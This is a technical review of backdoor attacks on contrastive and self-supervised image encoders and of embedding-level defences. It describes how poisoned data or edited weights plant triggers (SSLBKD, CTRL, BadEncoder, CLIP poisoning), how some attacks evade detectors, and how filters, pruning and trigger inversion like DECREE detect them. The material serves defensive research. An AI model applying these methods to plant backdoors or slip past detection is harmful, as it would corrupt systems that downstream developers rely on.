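# Backdoor defences that work on the embeddings of self-supervised and contrastive encoders

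## How contrastive encoders are trained and how a backdoor enters the embedding

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, usually an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other systems use the embedding instead of the image. A developer might train a small classifier on embeddings to recognise traffic signs, or search a photo collection for the embeddings nearest to that of a query. One encoder can serve many such systems. Developers usually download an encoder or pay for access to one because they lack the images and computing power to train their own. Many encoders are trained with self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels.

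A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in an encoder. Ordinary inputs still get ordinary embeddings, but an input that carries a secret pattern, the trigger, gets an embedding chosen by the attacker. The trigger can be a small patch, a change in the image's frequencies or faint noise. Every system that relies on the encoder inherits the fault. Some defences are designed to detect or correct the fault in the embeddings, before any classifier makes a prediction. These defences depend on how training arranges the embeddings.

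### How training arranges the embeddings

Most systems compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A contrastive objective is a training loss that raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of other pairs. SimCLR, the method that *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced, makes two altered copies, or views, of every image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. For a view $x$ with its partner $x^+$ and a set of negatives $x^-$, the usual loss is InfoNCE, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in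 *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, give in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{s(x,x^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, the positive pair has similarity 0.9, and two negatives have similarities 0.1 and −0.2. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67, so the fraction is 6.05/7.94 = 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the positive pair's similarity were only 0.3, the fraction would be 0.49 and the loss 0.71. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss over the dataset.

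The contrastive loss does not use class labels, so two photographs of different dogs count as a negative pair. Their embeddings still tend to be close together, because the encoder learns to rely on features that survive cropping and recolouring, and dogs share many of these features. A trigger that survives the same alterations can become another.

MoCo compares each view with a stored dictionary of other embeddings, as *BYEL* (2022) summarises it. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), uses no negative pairs. It trains one network to predict the embedding that a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first, produces for another view of the same image. BYOL is therefore self-supervised but not strictly contrastive, though the backdoor literature treats the two kinds of method together.

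OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains an image encoder and a text encoder to map their inputs to the same space. An image and its own caption form a positive pair, and each mismatched pair in the batch is a negative, so a batch of 1,024 images and their captions yields over a million negatives. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The shared space also allows zero-shot classification, which requires no labelled images. A developer writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a dog"), encodes the sentences, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence is nearest.

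### A backdoor as a condition on embeddings

For a classifier, one can define a backdoor by the wrong label it produces. An encoder produces no labels, so the definition has to concern embeddings. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describe triggered inputs as occupying regions of the embedding space that the attacker controls. More precisely, two things hold in a backdoored encoder. Almost any image with the trigger on it, whatever the image shows, lands close to one point or cluster, the target embedding. And clean inputs keep their place, meaning that their similarities to one another are about what they would have been without the attack. (The second condition has to concern similarities, since two encoders trained separately will not share coordinates even when both are clean.)

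Consider an invented example with three-dimensional embeddings. A clean truck has the embedding (1, 0, 0), a clean dog (0, 1, 0) and a clean bird (0, 0, 1), both before and after the attack. In the clean encoder, adding the trigger changes an image's embedding only slightly, moving the dog to (0.28, 0.96, 0) and the bird to (0.28, 0, 0.96). In the backdoored encoder, the trigger moves both close to the truck, with the dog at (0.96, 0.28, 0) and the bird at (0.96, 0, 0.28).

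| Pair of images | Cosine before the attack | Cosine after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and bird, both clean | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and truck, both clean | 0 | 0 |
| Dog with trigger, and the same dog without it | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Dog with trigger, and truck | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Dog with trigger, and bird with trigger | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A check that uses only clean images would find nothing, because the first two rows do not change. The last three rows change because the triggered dog image's embedding no longer reflects the image's content and is now close to the embeddings of trucks and of every other triggered input. Embedding-level defences mostly look for some version of these shifts, though later attacks are designed to hide them by spreading out triggered embeddings as clean ones are.

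Researchers usually measure an attack by its effect on a downstream classifier, which is trained on the embeddings for a particular task. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that this classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A successful attack has a high ASR and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

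### Planting the backdoor through the data

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) separates attacks that require control of training from attacks that only add poisoned samples to the training data. The second kind, data poisoning, is plausible because nobody checks hundreds of millions of scraped images before training on them.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested a backdoor attack on CLIP-style training with 3 million captioned images from the web. Each poisoned sample paired an image carrying a small patch with a caption about the target class. With 300 of these samples, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked on zero-shot classifiers about 50% of the time, and clean accuracy did not fall significantly. The review by Kuniyilh and Machacy reports a success rate above 90%, which does not match the original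 figure at this poisoning rate. Adding the patch to two unrelated images raised the cosine similarity of their embeddings from its usual value of about 0.1 to 0.78, five standard deviations higher.

With the number of poisoned samples fixed at 300, the attack was about as strong on a dataset of 3 million samples as on one of 50,000. Larger encoders were easier to backdoor, at least up to about 30 million parameters, the largest size tested.

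Carlini and Terzis also explain why poisoning a contrastive encoder is harder than poisoning a supervised classifier. In supervised learning, the attacker can teach the model a false label directly, whereas in contrastive learning the attacker can only influence an image's embedding and hope that someone else's classifier assigns it to the target class. Training can also fit a poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. Their results show that the attack's success can depend on the classifier, since an encoder could be vulnerable when used zero-shot but not when used with a linear classifier.

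Data poisoning does not require captions. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked encoders trained only on unlabelled images, using a method that later papers call SSLBKD. They poisoned 0.5% of the training images in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, by pasting a patch onto images from a single target class. They then trained encoders with MoCo v2, BYOL and a related method, MSF, put a linear classifier on each, and counted how many validation images with the patch the classifier wrongly assigned to that class.

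| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 59.0% | 60.1% |

These are averages over ten pairs of target class and trigger, on a validation set of about 5,000 images, so even BYOL's figure is less than a third of the set. The counts varied widely between pairs. For BYOL, the count was 3,682 with "gas mask" as the target and 289 with "vacuum cleaner". In a two-dimensional plot of the MoCo v2 embeddings, the triggered images are scattered among all the classes for the clean encoder but cluster beside the target class for the backdoored one.

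Saha and colleagues suspect that the patch works because it looks nearly the same in both views of an image, so the encoder can easily match the views by recognising it. Since the patch appears only on target-category images, the encoder would then associate it with that category. Two of their experiments fit this account. When they limited the patch to one of the two views, MoCo v2's false positives dropped from 461 to 52. The attack also hardly affected Jigsaw and RotNet, two older self-supervised methods that do not match views, although their clean accuracy of about 20% makes them poor substitutes.

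A random crop can cut off a patch trigger. The attack CTRL avoids this with a trigger in the frequency domain, a faint repeating pattern over the entire image that survives cropping and that people cannot see. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, tested CTRL and the patch attack SSLBKD with 1% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, CTRL reached an ASR of 62–85% depending on the training method, against 33–53% for SSLBKD. On ImageNet-100 the ranges were 20–39% and 6–10%. The abstract's figure of at least 99% holds for CIFAR-10 when the attacker uses a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned samples. The comparison probably understates how well a patch can work, since it used smaller images and a smaller patch than Saha and colleagues did.

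CTRL also shows why the attack targets a region of the embedding space and only indirectly a class. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on the 100-class set CIFAR-100, then built a CIFAR-10 classifier on it. The classifier correctly labelled 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. When the new task had no "truck" class, the classifier tended to assign triggered inputs to neighbouring classes such as "bus" or "pickup truck". The attack works by mixing poisoned samples with clean target-class samples in the same region. Researchers call this entanglement, and it makes the poisoned samples hard to pick out.

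### Planting the backdoor through the weights

In training manipulation, the attacker controls training or edits the weights of a finished encoder, then releases the result. The standard example is *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021). The attacker could be the organisation that trained the encoder, or someone who alters a clean public encoder and republishes it.

BadEncoder optimises the two conditions on embeddings directly. It changes a clean encoder so that triggered images get nearly the same embedding as one ordinary picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck, while clean images keep their original embeddings. Across six combinations of training data and downstream task, the ASR was between 95.0% and 99.7%, and clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point. Jia and colleagues also backdoored OpenAI's CLIP, with an ASR above 99% for both trained and zero-shot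 classifiers. The largest drop in accuracy they found with CLIP was from 94.6% to 92.8%, for zero-shot classification on the ten-class image set STL10. A single encoder could carry backdoors for three downstream tasks at once.

These numbers are much higher and steadier than those for data poisoning, as expected when the attacker sets the embeddings directly. The attack still depends on a downstream classifier that the attacker does not control. In one test, Jia and colleagues aimed the trigger at a different truck photograph, which the classifier did not recognise as a truck, and the ASR was 0.23%. A low ASR therefore does not prove that an encoder is clean, because the triggered inputs may have moved to a target embedding that the classifier labels as something else.

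BadEncoder and CTRL are still used as benchmarks. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), for example, uses them as its two test attacks for self-supervised encoders.

### What different defenders have to work with

An organisation that trains its own encoder is mainly concerned with data poisoning. It has the training data, so it can score every sample and remove suspicious ones before training or between training runs. It can also change the loss.

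A developer who downloads an encoder has its weights, and so can run any image through the network, compute gradients (how the embedding responds to small changes in the input or the weights), search for a trigger and retrain the encoder. The developer usually lacks the original training data and has to work with a modest collection of clean images. BadEncoder targets this situation. Data poisoning can also reach the developer, since an honest publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

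Customers of a paid API have the least access to the encoder, since they can only send an image and receive its embedding. They can compare that embedding with other embeddings, with the image itself, or with the output of a separate encoder they trust, called a reference encoder. They can also send altered copies of the image and see how far the embedding moves. If something looks wrong, they can reject the input, but they cannot repair the encoder.

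### Why class predictions give little away

Researchers developed most earlier backdoor defences for classifiers, and many of these look for a class that stands out from the rest. Contrastive training has no classes to examine. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) notes that many defences from supervised learning need class labels, which CLIP's training data lacks. A developer can build a downstream classifier later and inspect it, but that classifier covers only the developer's own classes, and the attacker may have chosen a target from another task.

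Neural Cleanse performs poorly even when the classifier contains the target class. It searches, class by class, for the smallest pattern that pushes all other inputs into that class, and raises an alarm if one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, indicated by an anomaly index above 2. Jia and colleagues ran it on three classifiers built on BadEncoder encoders and got 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, so it missed all three, the first narrowly. In the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, the index averaged 0.72 for a contrastive encoder with a frequency trigger. Contrastive learning may not explain that low score, because an ordinary supervised classifier with the same kind of trigger also averaged below the threshold, at 1.47. The patch trigger gives a fairer comparison, because Neural Cleanse clearly detected it in the supervised classifier, with an index of 4.57, but missed it in the contrastive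 encoder, with an index of 1.09.

STRIP, another defence that relies on predictions, lays other images over an input and checks whether the predicted class stays suspiciously constant. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean inputs, it caught 1.1% of the poisoned ones in the same study, no better than random flagging. MNTD trains a second model to tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones. Jia and colleagues found that it scored 50% on an even mix of the two. When they adapted it to examine encoders directly, it scored 52%. They tested that version on only six encoders and with less training than its designers had sometimes used, so the method may work better than that figure suggests.

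### Measuring a detector

ASR and clean accuracy evaluate an encoder or a repair. Many embedding-level defences are detectors, which give each sample a suspicion score and flag those above a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the share of flagged samples that are poisoned as loosening the threshold catches more of the poisoned samples. Its chance level is the share of poisoned samples in the data.

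The difference between AUROC and AUPRC matters when poisoned samples are rare. In a dataset the size of the one Carlini and Terzis used, with 300 poisoned samples among 3 million, a detector that catches 99% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones could have an AUROC of about 0.99. It would flag 297 poisoned samples and about 30,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged sample in a hundred would be poisoned. This is an excellent result for a trainer who can spare 1% of the data, but someone who wants to know which samples an attacker planted would still have to go through 30,000 false alarms. AUPRC reflects that problem, unlike AUROC, though even a weak AUPRC here would be far above the chance level of 0.0001.

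## Whether poisoned and clean embeddings can be told apart

Many backdoor defences for supervised classifiers separate poisoned training samples from clean ones by looking inside the network. They rely on the network learning poisoned samples sooner than clean ones and representing them separately from clean samples with the same label. If the same were true of contrastive encoders, a trainer could reuse these defences almost unchanged.

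### Separability in supervised models

The first regularity is called the latent separability assumption. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) defines it as the assumption that, in the embedding space of a backdoored model, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters, while the samples of any other class form only one. A defender can then look for the class with two clusters.

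Supervised training gives some reason to expect that poisoned and clean embeddings can be told apart. The loss depends only on the label that the network outputs, so a poisoned image and a clean image of a truck can have quite different embeddings as long as the final layer labels both "truck". The trigger is also easier to learn than the class, because it varies much less from image to image than trucks do. The loss on poisoned samples therefore often drops within a few epochs (passes through the training data), well before the loss on clean samples does.

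Neither regularity always holds, even in supervised models. *FLARE* (2024) compares layers of backdoored classifiers. Under one version of the patch attack BadNets, poisoned and clean samples were separable in shallow and middle layers but much less so in deeper ones. Under a version of WaNet, which warps the image slightly, they were not clearly separable in most layers. An attacker can also suppress the separation by keeping the trigger's signal from becoming unusually strong and by linking the backdoor to the features of the main task. Contrastive training seems to create such a link even if the attacker doesn't try to.

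### The same attacks under two kinds of training

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues is the main test of the premise on contrastive encoders. They ran matching attacks on supervised classifiers and on encoders trained with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, all using ResNet-18. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and poisoned 1% of the training data. Most of the attacks added either a 5×5 patch or CTRL's frequency trigger to images from the target class, so the poisoned images had correct labels in the supervised version. The supervised models trained for 20 epochs and the contrastive encoders for 500, which gave them similar clean accuracy.

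In the supervised models, for every trigger, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on clean samples, whereas in the contrastive encoders both losses fell at about the same rate. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the poisoned samples had a slightly lower loss, but it fell at a similar rate.

The form of the contrastive loss may contribute to this. In SimCLR, two poisoned images in the same batch are a negative pair, so learning to recognise their shared trigger lowers one part of the loss and raises another. But BYOL behaves the same way without negative pairs, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

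Another experiment suggests that the training objective is the cause. Li and colleagues attached a classifier to a backdoored SimCLR encoder and fine-tuned both on labelled images, using 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned ones from the target class. The loss on the poisoned images now fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones, as in ordinary supervised learning.

### Measuring entanglement

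Two-dimensional plots of the CIFAR-10 embeddings showed a similar contrast. Poisoned samples and clean target-class samples formed well-separated clusters in the supervised model, but their clusters overlapped heavily in the contrastive encoder. Such plots can mislead because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so Li and colleagues also defined an entanglement ratio that uses the original embeddings.

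To compute it, they build a pool with the same number of images from every class and treat poisoned samples as one more class. They then take a separate test set $T$ of clean target-class images and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each in the pool. For an encoder $f$ and a class $c$, the entanglement ratio is the average share of those neighbours that belong to $c$:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } f(x) \text{ in class } c}{k}$$

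(The formula in the paper has an expectation over the pool as well, which taken literally would also divide by the pool's size. The version here follows the verbal description.)

Suppose that the target class is "truck", that $k = 5$, and that $T$ contains three clean trucks with these neighbours:

| Test image | Clean trucks | Poisoned samples | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Truck 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
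| Truck 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The ratio is 9/15 = 0.60 for clean trucks, 5/15 = 0.33 for poisoned samples and 1/15 = 0.07 for cars. The poisoned samples are therefore much closer to the trucks than the cars are. If the poisoned samples and clean trucks were perfectly mixed, their ratios would be equal.

In the supervised models, the ratio for poisoned samples was about the same as for any unrelated class, but in the contrastive encoders it was much higher. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, it was around 31%, about equal to the ratio for the target class. If neighbours were random, each of 101 equal groups would make up about 1% of them, so 31% indicates very strong mixing. Li and colleagues also found entanglement with the patch trigger and with three other network architectures.

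The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 results should be read with some caution. The stated pool has 800 images per class, but CIFAR-100 has only 600 and ImageNet-100 has 550, so the samples must have been smaller or drawn differently. A more serious problem is that 1% of the training data in either set is 500 images, as many as the target class has for training. If all the poisoned samples came from those images, the encoder saw no clean image of the class during training, and it is hardly surprising that poisoned and clean embeddings mix. CIFAR-10 is a better test because its 500 poisoned samples make up only a tenth of the target class.

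Poisoned and clean embeddings do not seem easier to tell apart at an earlier layer. Li and colleagues truncated a SimCLR encoder at several depths and trained a classifier on each output. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% at the shallowest cut to 83.1% at the deepest, and the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 86.4%. The entanglement ratios followed a similar pattern at every depth.

A detector may still work when the entanglement ratio is high, because the ratio describes the neighbours of clean samples, and the neighbours of poisoned samples can be quite different. If the poisoned samples form a tight cluster in the middle of the truck region, many clean truck samples will have poisoned neighbours, but the neighbours of each poisoned sample will mostly be poisoned too.

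### Why the samples mix

A contrastive encoder trains without labels. According to Li and colleagues, the poisoned images themselves connect the trigger to the target class. A poisoned truck image contains both a truck and the trigger, and the encoder can use either to match two views of the image. The truck's features place the image near clean trucks, and the trigger places it near other poisoned samples. When someone later adds the trigger to a picture of a dog, the picture's embedding moves towards the poisoned samples and ends up among the trucks.

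This account implies that a trigger can be too strong. If the encoder could match the views of poisoned images by the trigger alone, training would do little to make it represent the trucks in them, and the embeddings of the poisoned images would move away from the target class. In a supervised model, the label would still link the trigger to the target class, however strong the trigger was.

The experiments agree with this prediction. As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the frequency trigger, the supervised attack's ASR rose quickly and stayed around 100%. The contrastive attacks' ASR rose to its peak and then dropped, and the entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. Patch triggers on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images behaved the same way:

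| Patch size | ASR, SimCLR | ASR, BYOL | ASR, MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5×5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10×10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20×20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The individual values are not very precise. Another table in the same paper gives 33.2% for SimCLR with a 5×5 patch, where this one gives 57.0%. But the fall to almost zero is too large for such variation to explain, and it happened with all three methods.

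Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of clean images and of their triggered versions. This measures how much one embedding reveals about the other, which indicates how much of the original content survives in the triggered embedding. In the supervised models, mutual information fell to its minimum almost as soon as the trigger became effective. In the contrastive encoders, it decreased gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the original content remained. Such estimates are rough for high-dimensional embeddings, so the trend is more informative than the values.

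An attacker who can only add training images thus appears to need some entanglement between poisoned and clean embeddings to succeed. A very strong trigger would make the poisoned samples easier to separate, but it would also make the attack fail.

### Supervised defences on contrastive encoders

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on the speed of learning. It isolates the training samples whose loss drops fastest, then reverses training on them so that the model unlearns the backdoor. Li and colleagues measured what share of the poisoned samples it isolated on CIFAR-10:

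| Share of training data isolated | Frequency trigger, supervised | Frequency trigger, SimCLR | Patch trigger, supervised | Patch trigger, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% | 99.6% | 24.3% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 43.6% |

Random selection would find 1% of the poisoned samples in the first row and 5% in the second. ABL is therefore close to useless on contrastive encoders at 1% isolation, but at 5% it finds about eight times as many samples with the frequency trigger as random selection would. The loss contains some information about which samples carry the trigger, but too little to remove them all without discarding too many clean samples.

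Activation clustering and SCAn rely on poisoned and clean samples being separated in the embedding space. Both need class labels, which Li and colleagues supplied for the test. Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and flags the class where the division fits best. On the SimCLR encoder, the target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the method flagged a clean class instead.

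SCAn separates each embedding into a part shared by its class and a part that varies within it, then looks for a class whose embeddings fit a mixture of two groups better than a single group. When it wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, it caught 28.0% of inputs with the frequency trigger under contrastive training and 66.5% under supervised training. The difference was much smaller for the patch trigger, at 63.3% against 71.8%. Entanglement seems to make SCAn less effective but not useless, and its detection rate depends on the type of trigger as well as the type of training.

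Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, so it removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall. In the supervised model, removing about 240 neurons reduced the ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, ASR and accuracy fell together, and the backdoor disappeared only when almost all the neurons in the layer had been removed.

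The results for defences that use class predictions are harder to attribute to contrastive training. With 1% of clean inputs flagged, STRIP caught 0.8% of patch-triggered inputs in the contrastive case. In the supervised case, it caught only 2.4% when the poisoned samples had correct labels, but 30.6% when the attacker had mislabelled them. Neural Cleanse missed the frequency trigger in both the supervised model and the contrastive encoder. Li and colleagues partly attribute the contrastive failures to the trigger type, since Neural Cleanse has difficulty reconstructing a trigger that is not a fixed patch.

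A separate test gives a less bleak picture. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, adapted several supervised detectors to a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the data carrying CTRL's trigger. They removed the flagged samples, retrained, and measured the ASR again:

| Detector | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples wrongly flagged | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
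| No defence | – | – | 81.4% |
| Spectral | 1.2% | 1.5% | 81.3% |
| ABL | 20.2% | 1.3% | 46.6% |
| Activation clustering | 36.8% | 21.3% | 36.5% |
| Beatrix | 73.4% | 2.8% | 16.8% |
| ASSET | 97.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Spectral flags samples that stand out along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, and it found almost none of the poisoned samples. Beatrix compares correlations among each sample's features and found nearly three-quarters of them. So poisoned samples can differ from clean ones in other ways even when the distances between their embeddings don't separate them. ABL also did better than in the study by Li and colleagues, which suggests that how researchers adapt a detector to unlabelled training affects how well it works.

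Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, creates a difference between poisoned and clean samples rather than relying on one that already exists. It trains a detector network in two alternating steps. The first minimises the variance of the network's outputs on 1,000 trusted clean images. The second increases the variance on the training samples that currently look most suspicious. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples, but only the second has much effect on poisoned ones, which therefore end up with high variance.

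Pan and colleagues justify the search for such a detector with Le Cam's bound from statistics. If the distributions of clean and triggered images are separated by a total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap, the best possible detector has an error of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. When the trigger never occurs in clean images, $\mathrm{TV} = 1$ and the error is zero. This guarantees that a perfect detector exists for the images, but not for their embeddings, because an encoder can discard part of the difference. The bound also does not show how to find the detector.

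The same paper also shows that entanglement of poisoned and clean embeddings, though more typical of contrastive training, can occur in supervised models. Spectral, activation clustering and ABL found none of the poisoned samples when supervised classifiers were attacked with Narcissus, whose optimised trigger resembles features of the target class. Poisoned and clean embeddings also overlapped more when a supervised model started from a pre-trained network than when it was trained from scratch.

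### A dense cluster inside the target class

Li and colleagues noticed that triggered inputs, although close to the target class, were packed much more tightly than clean ones. They measured the average distance between pairs of embeddings in each group and rescaled the results so that triggered inputs, which had the smallest average, scored 0. Every clean class scored at least 0.56. The trigger features that tie the poisoned samples to each other therefore leave a measurable difference even when those samples are entangled with the target class.

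They used this mark to filter the training data with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points within a chosen distance of each other and needs at least $N_{\min}$ points to form a cluster. The defender removes the densest clusters and retrains the encoder. Without the filter, the SimCLR encoder had an ASR of 98.3% and a clean accuracy of 82.1% at 1% poisoning.

| Poisoning rate | $N_{\min}$ | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
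|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A backdoor can still work after a filter removes most of the poisoned samples. In the last row, the filter removed 97.8% of them, but the remaining 2.2%, about 55 images, still gave an ASR of 59.8%. The stricter setting brings the ASR closer to the 10% expected by chance in a ten-class task, but it also removes a tenth of the clean data. At 1% poisoning, OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that depends less on its settings, removed 99.6% of the poisoned samples and no clean ones. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

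The second trial tested data-free pruning, which decides what to remove without using images. For each channel in a layer, it uses the weights to compute an upper bound on how strongly the channel can react to a change in its input. It then removes every channel whose bound exceeds $\mu + u\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer and $u$ is a setting. With $u = 2.4$, the contrastive encoder's ASR fell to 14.3% and its accuracy was 80.4%. Only a narrow range of $u$, about 2.2 to 3.0, worked well, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for the supervised model. Li and colleagues chose $u$ by finding where accuracy begins to drop, which requires labelled test images, so the complete procedure does need some data.

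Combining the two methods can make up for a badly tuned filter. Pruning the encoder with 43.8% ASR in the table reduced its ASR to 12.6%, with an accuracy of about 79.6%.

A later test reproduced these results only in part. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeated both defences against CTRL on all three datasets with all three training methods. Filtering with DBSCAN left an ASR of 47–52% on CIFAR-10, 63–75% on CIFAR-100 and 37–49% on ImageNet-100. Filtering and pruning together left an ASR of 13–35% across the nine combinations. Better settings might have helped, because Zhu and colleagues were testing these methods as competitors to their own, and their CIFAR-10 result for SimCLR is close to what Li and colleagues got with the looser filter. But a defender who does not know which samples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best settings.

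### Other attacks and other encoders

Li and colleagues studied only attacks that add images to the training data of an image-only encoder. They leave open whether the findings extend to encoders trained on both text and images, or to self-supervised methods such as masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Pan and colleagues tried CTRL on a masked autoencoder and got an attack success rate of only 15.9%, so the attack may depend on training the encoder to match different views of an image.

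Entanglement is not necessary when the attacker controls the encoder's training. BadEncoder, by Jia and colleagues, pulls triggered embeddings directly towards the embedding of a chosen truck photograph, so it does not need trucks in the poisoned images to guide the trigger. The developer who downloads the encoder also has no poisoned training set to filter. A simple attack of this type should produce a tight cluster of triggered embeddings, but an attacker who writes the loss can add a term to prevent this. The later attack DRUPE does so by making triggered embeddings follow the distribution of clean ones.

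A poisoned CLIP learns to link the trigger to the target class through the caption, whereas an image-only encoder learns the link through target-class features in the image. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, added triggers to 1,500 randomly chosen images out of 3 million and gave them captions about bananas. The images contained no bananas, yet the ASR exceeded 99% with all three triggers. The average cosine similarity between an image and its triggered version was about 0.19 in a poisoned CLIP, compared with 0.80 in a clean one (converted from the reported squared distances, 1.62 and 0.4). In a two-dimensional plot, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, far from their clean versions.

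That looks more like the separation seen in supervised models than the mixing Li and colleagues describe, although Bansal and colleagues compared each triggered image with its own clean version, not with clean images of bananas. Findings about density may not generalise either. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, poisoned samples have sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones, so a filter that removes the densest clusters could leave the poisoned samples in the training data.

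## Finding a trigger that makes embeddings collapse together

A developer who downloads an encoder can search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. In a simple backdoored encoder, stamping one small pattern on unrelated images makes their embeddings nearly identical, an effect called collapse. Some detectors use optimisation to find a pattern that causes collapse (trigger inversion) and flag the encoder if that pattern is unusually small.

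Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured collapse on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. They compared the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings with and without the trigger:

| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

A defender cannot repeat this measurement without knowing the trigger, so Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to search for a pattern with the same effect. DECREE needs no labels or downstream classifier.

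### How DECREE searches

DECREE describes a candidate trigger with two sets of adjustable numbers. The pattern $t$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. (The paper's formula has the mask the other way round, but minimising that mask would replace the whole image.)

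The search starts from a random mask and pattern. At each step, DECREE stamps the candidate on a batch of $N$ images, runs them through the encoder $E$, and averages the similarity over all pairs. It looks for the smallest mask that keeps this average above 0.99:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The problem has no target embedding, so the images' embeddings can land anywhere as long as they land close together. A solution always exists, because a mask of all ones turns every image into the same picture. In a backdoored encoder, a much smaller mask should be enough, since the attacker has trained the encoder to map images with a small pattern to one place in embedding space.

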